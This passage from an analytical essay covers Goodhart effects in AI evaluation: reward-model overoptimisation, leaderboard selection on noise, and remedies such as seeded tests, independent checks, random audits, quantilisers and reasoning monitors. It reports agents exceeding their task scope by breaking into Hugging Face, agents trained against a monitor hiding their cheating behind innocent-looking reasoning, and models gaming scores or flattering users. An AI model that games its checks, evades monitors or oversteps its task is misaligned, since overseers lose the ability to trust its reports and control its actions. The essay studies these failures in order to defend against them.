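Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the number of drafts, large amounts of optimisation require very many drafts. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, on tasks such as summarisation, before results on the true goal began to worsen. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 drafts per response to go as far. But small numbers of drafts can help a lot. OpenAI tried the method on WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web, and people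 preferred its answers significantly more often when the best of four was chosen. Choosing the best of 64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

### How the real score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise responses against a learned judge before results on the real goal get worse. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" judge, as the goal. The gold judge picked the better response in each pair, and they trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised responses against a proxy judge and had the gold judge score the results.

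As they optimised harder, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves describe the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the judge and the method. The table uses invented values for best-of-n sampling, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.2:

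| Drafts (n) | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Four drafts provide almost two-thirds of the possible gain in the gold score, which peaks at around 150 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, the gold score is hardly better than with four. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so someone watching only that score would miss the decline.

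Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

Larger judges were harder to over-optimise. They had a smaller β and led to better gold scores. More training data also helped, but judges of every size did little better than chance until they had seen about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger model to write the responses did not help in the same way. Responses from a 6-billion-parameter writer started out better than those from a 1.2-billion-parameter writer and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes of writer provide only limited evidence, but the result suggests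 that a company can't rely on a better assistant to make up for a weak judge.

The experiment also casts doubt on using divergence as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding the usual penalty for diverging from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

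"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in the gold score to extremal effects. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than those in the training data, where extra length may no longer improve quality. Independent, normally distributed noise alone could not have caused the fall.

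The experiment's main weakness is that the gold standard was itself a model. The proxy judges had the same basic design as the gold judge, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, and a real person might have objected to responses that both scored highly. The gold judge could also have been wrong about the strange responses that heavy optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

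### What later work has added

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate judge. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls over-optimisation the best-known challenge in reward modelling.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy in best-of-n sampling stops improving or falls beyond about 64 to 256 drafts. For example, suppose each draft has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, and the judge ranks correct drafts above incorrect ones, except that one incorrect draft in 1,000 contains something that earns it the top score. Fifty drafts will include a correct one 99.5 per cent of the time. The company will send a correct draft 65 per cent of the time with 10 drafts, 95 per cent with 50, and only 41 per cent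 with 1,000. The best number of drafts depends on how common such errors are, so no single range can suit every judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for this relationship. Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxy judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score its picks reached.

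They found that the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is extremely slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that quantity by only 40 per cent. Their mathematical model, in which the quality of responses is normally distributed, gives a reason. If K is the divergence and M the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

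√(the smaller of K and log M)

Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the judge contains too little information to justify more optimisation. A developer with more comparisons can therefore optimise only slightly harder.

The slow growth is better established than its exact formula. For the smallest judge, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, the plain logarithm 99.0 per cent and a straight line only 57.1 per cent. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels, the plain logarithm fitted that judge slightly better. They increased the number of comparisons by going from two prompts to 1,000, so part of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts. Their gold standard was itself a model. They leave to future work any tests with human preferences or with training of the model that writes the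 responses.

Instead of training a judge, many companies now give a general language model written criteria. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied how such judges grade AI agents. A typical mistake is to pass an agent that politely confirms a booking when the booking has failed. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a judge with generic criteria passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts. With criteria that the researchers developed from attempts with known outcomes, it passed 11.5 per cent. The whole difference came from three attempts, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Optimising against the judge's score makes this mistake more serious, because best-of-n sampling will tend to select a polished false confirmation over an honest report of failure.

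### A legal model that gained reward without answering

The judges in Gao and colleagues' experiment learned from examples of good and bad responses. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the model was trained on a much cruder score that rewarded only citations, legal terms and length, and it mostly stopped giving answers.

For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 whether or not it was right, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0. The score rose with length up to about 308 words, more than the model had room to write, so a response could keep scoring higher by getting longer until it had no room left for the answer.

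The damage appeared early. These are the results at three points in the first tenth of training, with accuracy measured on 84 questions that the model had not trained on:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 33.3% |

The initial improvement that Gao and colleagues found does not appear here, which makes sense because the proxy contained no information about which answer was right. By the end, accuracy had fallen on all 16 types of question and was zero on nine of them.

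Even a measure based on correctness could have missed the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 test questions, the average would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. Scoring an unanswered question as 0 may be sensible if a person will take it over, but it hides the problem if the user goes without an answer.

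Two checks on the responses also failed. One was a score designed to detect text that looked impressively legal regardless of correctness. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and almost every response scored about the same. The score depended mainly on length, one of the things the training rewarded, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. The other check tested whether citations had a plausible format. All 12 case names it found after training passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times, but a plausible format doesn't show that a case exists. More generally, training a model against a monitor can reduce the monitor's alarms without reducing the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

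The experiment used one model, one training run and one set of weights for the three features. It shows that a bad score can ruin a model's answers, but most developers would at least include correctness in the score if they could measure it.

### A gate that may have let harmful changes through

Developers can also use an automated score to select changes to an agent. In Wang (2026), *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, an agent shops in a simulated online store with 1,000 products and revises its own skills. Each skill is a list of four settings, such as which search result to open and what price range to accept. In each round, a language model proposes a few edits and the agent tries the edited skills on 20 tasks. A gate keeps the edits only if the agent's average score, from 0 to 1, is higher than the current version's on the same tasks.

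Wang compared the gate's scores with scores on 60 fresh tasks, pooling the results of six runs:

| Tasks | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The gate's own tasks, for changes it accepted | +0.0064 |
| Fresh tasks, for the final skills | −0.0486 |

A gap like this can arise without any cheating. An edit's measured gain depends partly on which 20 tasks the gate uses, and the gate tends to accept edits that happen to do well on those tasks, so the gain shrinks on new ones. The gate also used the same tasks in every round, so edits that helped only on those tasks could accumulate.

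Selecting edits that scored well by luck can explain why a gain disappears, but a fall in the true score also requires harmful edits. Suppose every proposed edit lowers the agent's true score by 0.05, and the error from using only 20 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.07. The gate will still accept about 24 per cent of the edits, and these will appear to raise the score by 0.04 on average. With 80 tasks, the error would halve and the gate would accept about 8 per cent.

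The gate's tasks were a noisy measure. In one run, the same unedited skills scored 0.257 on the training tasks and 0.100 on the gate's tasks, a difference about 25 times the reported gain of 0.0064. Wang argues that noise could not have produced changes in opposite directions. However, he gives no confidence interval, and changes this small could easily differ in sign by chance. The six runs covered three sizes of skill library, with two runs each, and all used the same language model and one kind of task.

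It is also unclear how Wang arrived at the smaller figure, 0.0064. The 17 accepted changes in the six runs listed in the same appendix raised the gate's score by an average of about 0.04 each, so the 0.0064 may come from other runs or another method of calculation. The experiment is therefore a useful example of how to look for this problem, by scoring accepted changes on tasks the gate has never used, but it is weak evidence that the agent got worse.

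### Choosing which score to publish

Public leaderboards also let companies select on noise. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site automatically turns the votes into scores, using essentially the same formula that reward models use. A high position attracts customers and press coverage.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Because the scores are noisy, publishing only the highest favours versions that scored well partly by luck.

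To measure this, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two such scores will publish the higher one. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

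LMArena estimated the boost at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. The two estimates are compatible, since the error shrinks with more votes. LMArena was also right to object to a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which private testing appeared to add far more. The simulated gain depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary, and their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

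Fresh votes correct for luck, but a version that really does appeal more to the site's users keeps its advantage. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That depends on how closely those preferences match what matters in other uses, and optimising for approval can reward flattery, as it did with GPT-4o. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the operators describe the version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the leaderboard separately.

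Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the site would help a model do well there. As they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. That is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one automated score without becoming much better in general.

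LMArena has since changed some of its rules. If a company tests more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena marks the published score as provisional until the released model has received 2,000 fresh votes. In a policy updated in April, Arena (2026), as the site is now called, requires a company that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The first rule reduces the effect of luck, and the second prevents a company from advertising a different model's score. A company can still comply with both by releasing the version that voters like best, even if another version gives more accurate answers.

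## How to keep a proxy useful

Most remedies for a misleading proxy, including Arena's demand for fresh votes, address only one kind of problem. A company needs to know whether its proxy is ambiguous, incomplete or too heavily optimized before choosing a remedy.

### Sampling blocked and passed responses

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous count is to have people judge a random sample of responses without knowing what the gate decided. In the three cases with 590 firings, suppose the company labels 100 of the blocked responses and 400 of the 9,410 that passed. The table gives the expected result in each case, with 95 per cent intervals for the true figures:

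| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified blocks, out of 100 labelled | 68 | 27 | 85 |
| Interval for the gate's precision | 58–76% | 19–36% | 77–91% |
| Bad responses, out of 400 passed ones labelled | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Interval for the share of passed responses that are bad | 0.4–2.5% | 0.1–1.8% | 3.5–7.9% |
| Bad responses sent to customers, by that interval | 37–239 | 13–170 | 325–743 |

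The blocked responses identify Case B, where most blocks are mistakes. They barely separate Case A from Case C, and a slightly unlucky draw would make their intervals overlap. The passed responses clearly identify Case C but don't distinguish Case A from Case B. The company needs both samples to tell all three cases apart.

Labelling more blocked responses would distinguish Case A from Case C, but it would not show how many bad responses the gate misses. In Case A, the gate makes 400 justified blocks and 190 mistaken ones, and lets through 100 bad responses. If a second gate made the same blocks but let through 1,000 bad responses, a reviewer who read every blocked response would see no difference between the two.

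The main drawback of labelling is the time it takes people, which grows quickly when bad responses are rare. In Case A, the gate's sensitivity estimated from the labels is about 80 per cent, but the true figure could be from about 60 to 90 per cent because the estimate of missed responses is based on four examples. The company would have to label about 2,850 passed responses from each case to have an 80 per cent chance of telling Case A from Case B by passed responses alone.

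*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends sampling more heavily from the kinds of work where failures matter, then weighting the results by how common each kind is. Suppose 1,000 of the passed responses concern refunds, where the assistant makes most of its mistakes. The company labels 200 of these and 200 of the other 8,410, and finds 14 bad responses about refunds and one about something else. That implies about 70 bad refund responses and 42 others, or 112 in total. Treating the 400 labels as one random sample would give an estimate of 353.

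Sampling fails if the reviewers are wrong, even occasionally. If they mark one good response in 100 as bad, they will report about eight bad responses in Case A instead of four. Sampling also fails if the company saves money by reviewing only responses on which the gate and a second automated judge disagree. As Jarmak points out, that leaves out every mistake they share.

### Seeded tests

Sampling is slow partly because reviewers have to wait for bad responses to turn up. In a seeded test, the company mixes known good and bad responses into the gate's ordinary work and counts how often the gate fires on each kind, which measures its sensitivity and false positive rate directly. The test needs both kinds. Yeo tested a gate only on code it should reject and so missed its many false alarms.

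In an illustration by Jarmak, an automated grader flags 32 of 40 known defects and 12 of 80 acceptable pieces of work, giving it a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 15 per cent. Neither rate depends on the mix of cases, so testers can include as many defects as they like. Precision, the share of flags that are justified, falls as defects become rarer. It is 73 per cent in the test (32 of 44 flags) but would be 22 per cent if only 5 per cent of real work were defective.

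A test of this size gives only rough estimates. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 65 to 90 per cent for sensitivity and from about 9 to 24 per cent for the false positive rate. With 80 known good responses, the gate in Case A would fire on one or two, and the gate in Case B on three or four. Telling those gates apart reliably would take more than 800 known good responses for each.

Matched pairs of answers can reveal why a gate fails. Jarmak suggests testing a judge on pairs that differ in one important fault, and on pairs that differ only in irrelevant padding. The company could write a correct answer about refunds, then make a copy that changes the refund period from 30 days to 14. If the gate passes both, it probably isn't checking the period. If it passes a wrong answer only after someone adds three polite paragraphs, it is responding to length.

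Seeded tests are misleading when the seeds are easier to judge than real responses, or when they become familiar. If the developers adjust the gate until it catches every seed, the result is weak evidence of how well the gate catches mistakes that nobody planted. The company can hold back some seeds and never use them to adjust the gate, but it will need new ones as the assistant starts making different mistakes.

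The method also works for employees who check drafts, as long as they know that some drafts contain planted errors. It is a poor way to measure how many failures customers notice, because the company would have to give some customers false answers on purpose.

### Reporting a count beside what it could damage

A different remedy helps when someone can improve a count by neglecting something it leaves out. The company reports a second measure that gets worse when people do this. Jarmak describes a scorer for coding agents that briefly rewarded *recall*, the share of relevant files an agent found. An agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire repository. Jarmak withdrew the reward the next day and made the default score one that combines recall with precision, here the share of returned files that are relevant:

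F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 of a repository's 1,000 files are relevant, an agent that returns every file has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02. An agent that returns eight relevant files and two irrelevant ones scores 0.8 on all three. Jarmak says this closed one loophole but did not make the scorer immune to gaming.

The counts in the earlier examples need different companions:

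| A lower count of | Could come from | So report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter firings | A less strict gate | The share of passed responses that reviewers judge bad |
| Filter firings | Vaguer answers | The share of customers whose problem the company solved |
| Filter firings | Fewer checks | The number of checks |
| User corrections | A hidden feedback button | Failures in a random sample of conversations |
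| Driver takeovers | Drivers waiting longer | Dangerous moments in the recordings when nobody took over |

A pair of measures protects only against gaming that someone has anticipated. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends asking in advance how people could cheat a proposed measure, but warns against dictating exactly how they should work. For example, a school that counts teachers' classroom hours may discourage lesson planning. If it also requires a fixed number of planning hours, teachers can no longer choose the activities that would help their pupils most.

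Adding the two measures together makes the sum another target. With equal weights, 30 fewer filter triggers would offset 30 more false promises to customers. Rejecting any release with too many false promises prevents that trade-off, but it will also block good versions if the count is noisy. If the second measure is only advisory, managers under pressure may ignore it.

### Several independent checks

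When false claims are getting past a check, the company can add others. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a simple bound for AI agents that report on their own success. Each check detects a false claim with some probability, and the review rejects a claim if any check objects. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is the product of their miss rates:

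chance of escape = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the sensitivity of the first check, and k is the number of checks. If each check catches 80 per cent of false claims, one check misses 20 per cent, two miss 4 per cent and three miss 0.8 per cent. Several checks that need few resources can therefore work better than one that needs many. Three that each miss half of all false claims would together miss 12.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the single, more resource-intensive check.

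Su presents the product as a limit on the share of claims that are false, but the proof limits only undetected false claims as a share of all claims made. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. Two checks that together miss 4 per cent of false claims let through 36, or 3.6 per cent of all claims made. If the company also accepts all 100 true claims, 26 per cent of the 136 claims it accepts are false.

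The bound also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate when any one check can reject a response. If three independent checks each fire on 2 per cent of good responses, at least one fires on 5.9 per cent. In Case A, the number of good responses blocked would rise from 190 to about 560.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose 10 per cent of false claims are of a kind that no check can detect, perhaps because every check reads a log that the agent itself writes. Each check still misses 20 per cent of false claims when tested alone, but adding more of them soon stops helping:

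| Number of checks | False claims missed if checks are independent | False claims missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The problem gets worse if the agent learns where the blind spot is, because it can then limit its false claims to ones the checks can't detect. Su accepts that the bound fails if an agent can influence which check examines it, and asks companies to report where independence fails.

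Seeded tests can reveal a blind spot that two checks share, but only if testers thought to plant errors of that kind. If each check catches 80 per cent of 200 planted errors and their misses are independent, both should miss about eight of the same errors. If both miss 22, as in the example above, the combined protection is much weaker than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

Agreement between checks isn't evidence that they are right, because two graders that approve everything always agree. Language models used as judges may share training data, instructions and tendencies. Jarmak uses judges from different model families to reduce this overlap but doesn't assume that this makes their errors independent. Ordinary code doesn't share those tendencies, so it is the better check when it can do the job, such as checking whether the refund period in an answer matches the company's policy.

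Jarmak thinks who controls the checks matters more than whether their results are correlated. Jarmak's review system reads its rules from the established version of the code, so nobody can submit a change that also weakens the rules for judging it. If the rules are missing, the check fails instead of approving everything. The equivalent for the company with the assistant would be a gate whose settings the assistant's developers can't edit.

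### Checks that people can't predict

Nobody can adapt to a check without knowing when it will happen or what it will measure. Su therefore selects audits at random, and argues that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that cheats. Random audits don't need to be frequent if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a supplier gains £10 from each false claim that gets through, and the company audits 5 per cent of claims. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the penalty for a caught claim exceeds £190.

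Manheim discusses two stronger versions: keeping the measure secret, and choosing the weights of several measures after the work is done. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and it works only if they understand the real goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the measure. Choosing weights afterwards delays feedback and lets whoever chooses them favour friends. All of these methods can seem unfair, especially when a public authority uses them.

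### Tracking the link between proxy and quality

The remedies so far check the proxy at one moment. A link that was strong in January may be weak by June, particularly if developers have spent the months in between improving the score. Jarmak proposes measuring the link itself at every release:

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of producing responses to them.
2. Record the proxy's score for each response, and have experts judge its quality separately.
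3. Calculate how closely the scores and judgements agree.
4. Repeat all of this with the same tasks for each new release, and compare the results.

If the average score rises while the link weakens, Jarmak would treat that as an incident to investigate, even if the product still meets its targets. Until someone has re-established the link, the company could still use the proxy for diagnosis but should not use it to decide what to release. Raising the pass mark would be a mistake, because it selects even harder on a suspect score.

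Rechecking the proxy against expert judgements at each release addresses the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which the proxy score kept climbing after real quality had peaked. This requires a new round of judgements each time, and a small round may not be enough. Suppose the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.60 to 0.45. A drop of that size could easily be chance with 100 judged responses from each release, but almost certainly isn't with 400. The company should decide in advance which statistic to use, or its analysts may keep looking until they find one that hasn't changed.

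A weaker correlation isn't enough on its own to identify the cause. The assistant may have found a loophole, or the experts may have become stricter. The correlation can also weaken harmlessly because nearly every response is now good, which leaves differences in score that are mostly noise, as with the high-scoring drafts in the discussion of the regressional effect.

The fixed tasks can become outdated as customers' questions change. A gate may still work well on last year's questions while failing on questions about a new product. Jarmak therefore recommends separately reviewing whether the tasks still resemble current work. If they don't, the company should choose new ones and start a new series instead of quietly updating the old one.

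Nobody has shown how well this works in practice for coding agents. Jarmak built a version that has never run on live data. It compares an evaluator's scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days, and blocks publication of headline results if the correlation drops too far.

### Limiting how hard anyone optimises

A company that can't find a better proxy can optimize the one it has less heavily, for example by stopping training early. If it has people judge a sample of responses at intervals during training, it can keep the version from just before quality began to fall, without the formal stopping rules of Karwowski and colleagues. Noise in the sample will sometimes make the company stop too soon or too late.

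Another way is to set a standard and offer nothing for exceeding it. Manheim's example is a bonus for salespeople who reach a fixed target, which gives them less reason to steal credit from colleagues or harass customers than an unlimited commission would. The company could similarly require a filter firing rate below 3 per cent and give no credit for reaching 1 per cent.

Such limits can have the opposite effect. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that airlines came to treat the legal maximum on flight crews' duty hours as a target, and suggests that crews may now be more overworked than before the limit existed. People may also stop trying once they reach the standard. Pressure can also build near the threshold, as it did in English hospitals when patients' waits approached the four-hour limit.

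A more precise method for automated scores is the *quantiliser*, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, which chooses at random among the best options instead of taking the top one. A 10 per cent quantiliser ranks the assistant's drafts by score and picks at random from the top tenth. No draft is then more than 10 times as likely to be sent as it would be if the company always sent the assistant's first draft. The average harm is therefore at most 10 times what it would be without selection.

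To see what this buys, take the earlier example in which quality and noise are equally variable, with and without the bug that adds 10 points to one score in 1,000:

| Rule | Average quality without the bug | Chance of sending a draft with the bug | Average quality with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| Send a random draft from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |
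| Send the best-scoring of 10 drafts | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| Send the first draft | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

The quantiliser gives up almost half of the available improvement without the bug, but does better than taking the top score when the bug is present. That advantage would be much larger if the bug made responses harmful instead of average.

The third row suggests that a quantiliser isn't always worth the extra drafts. Choosing the best of only 10 drafts also makes any draft at most 10 times as likely, and it achieves nearly the same quality with one-hundredth as many drafts. The quantiliser's advantage is that it gets the highest average score possible under that 10-times limit.

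The guarantee depends on the quality of the original drafts. If one draft in 10 contains a false promise and the judge scores false promises highly, every draft in the top tenth could contain one. A 10-fold increase in a rare harm may also be unacceptable when the company sends 10,000 responses a week. With the bug in the table, the quantiliser would send about 100 affected responses a week, compared with about 10 if the company sent first drafts.

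### Keeping a count for diagnosis only

The company can also collect a count without attaching a reward to it. This costs little, and the count can still serve as a warning. Manheim compares such measures to a strange noise from a car engine, from which the driver can tell that something is wrong but not what. The company could use a performance measure to find out which employees are struggling and which could help them, instead of using it to decide bonuses.

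It is hard to keep a metric to its original purpose. Manheim's example is a reading test for Year 1 pupils in the UK. Its designers meant it to identify children at risk of falling behind, and researchers found it useful for that, but it soon became a way of judging teachers and schools. Once a number exists, a manager who needs to compare two teams will be tempted to use it. As with the Human Development Index, people may also care about the number even if the company promises not to use it.

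With AI agents, a count can become a target without anyone intending it. Jarmak discusses monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. If the system retries a task whenever the monitor objects, it selects for attempts that the monitor misses. Suppose an agent can complete a task only by cheating, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of its attempts. A single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, but with 10 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 89 per cent. A team that always picks the instructions that trigger the fewest alarms also selects for cheating that the monitor misses, but more slowly.

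Jarmak advises sending flagged attempts to a person and keeping the monitor's verdict out of training and selection. This advice draws on an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which agents trained hard against such a monitor kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Light training against the monitor at first made the agents more capable and better behaved, but since nobody knows how much training is safe, Jarmak would give up those gains to keep the monitor informative.

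### One simple measure or many?

Writers disagree about which measures to use when a target is needed. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies train their models to chase flawed measures, such as user approval and completion rates on simple tasks, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. One of his examples is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the break-in was outside the task's scope, then justified continuing by citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that work only in well-defined domains such as law.

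Manheim favours several measures combined with human judgement. If a school's results depend half on reading and half on arithmetic, art doesn't affect them, so even a crude measure of art teaching could protect it. More measures also make gaming harder, because improving one often means sacrificing another. But Manheim acknowledges that every new measure can be gamed in its own way, and that staff may no longer know what to work on. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat in all the tests, and it takes up more teaching time.

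Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco raise a problem for both positions in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They argue that tests shape the AI models they measure, because developers train on what the tests reward. A model can adapt to a benchmark directly through its reward, whereas a teacher has to study an exam before teaching to it. On this view, adding a tenth benchmark achieves little if developers train on that one too. They want regulators to rely more on learning and inquiry and less on scores.

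Acemoglu recommends measures that are both simple and hard to game. These properties don't always go together, and the second is the one that protects a proxy. The number of filter firings is a very simple measure, but it is easy to game. Whether the correct refund reached a customer within five days is also simple, but it is much harder to fake because the evidence is in the bank's records, which the assistant can't edit.

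Confining a model to one domain doesn't provide that protection either. Sahoo and Shenk's model handled only yes-or-no legal questions, and it still mostly stopped answering them because its score was so easy to satisfy. Confinement might prevent the damage from spreading to other kinds of work, which is Acemoglu's larger concern. He suspects that retraining a whole model for each new task may distort its behaviour elsewhere.

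Neth's model gives some support for using many measures, because in it a fully maximised proxy drives everything it omits to the minimum. There is little experimental support. When Su simulated an AI agent and replaced a review that used several measures with one that measured only success, the share of false claims barely changed, from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent. This is weak evidence against using several measures, because the simulated agent's tendency to make false claims depended on how strongly its work was verified, not on how many measures the review used. Jarmak cites a study of software testing in which a search guided by two measures found failures that searches guided by either measure alone missed, but doesn't claim that the result applies to coding agents.

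Human judgement can be biased. Employees can win good ratings from colleagues by flattering them, and a model can do the same with its users. Judgement also has to influence decisions, and OpenAI gave too little weight to its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o.

Separating rewards from oversight would resolve much of the disagreement. A reward needs a measure that people or models can't easily fake, even if it covers only part of the job. Oversight can use many imperfect measures, because people can investigate why two of them disagree. The company could pay a bonus for correct, on-time refunds, and use filter triggers, user corrections and labelled samples to decide what to investigate. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests keeping that bonus small, so that it doesn't draw effort away from the rest of the job.
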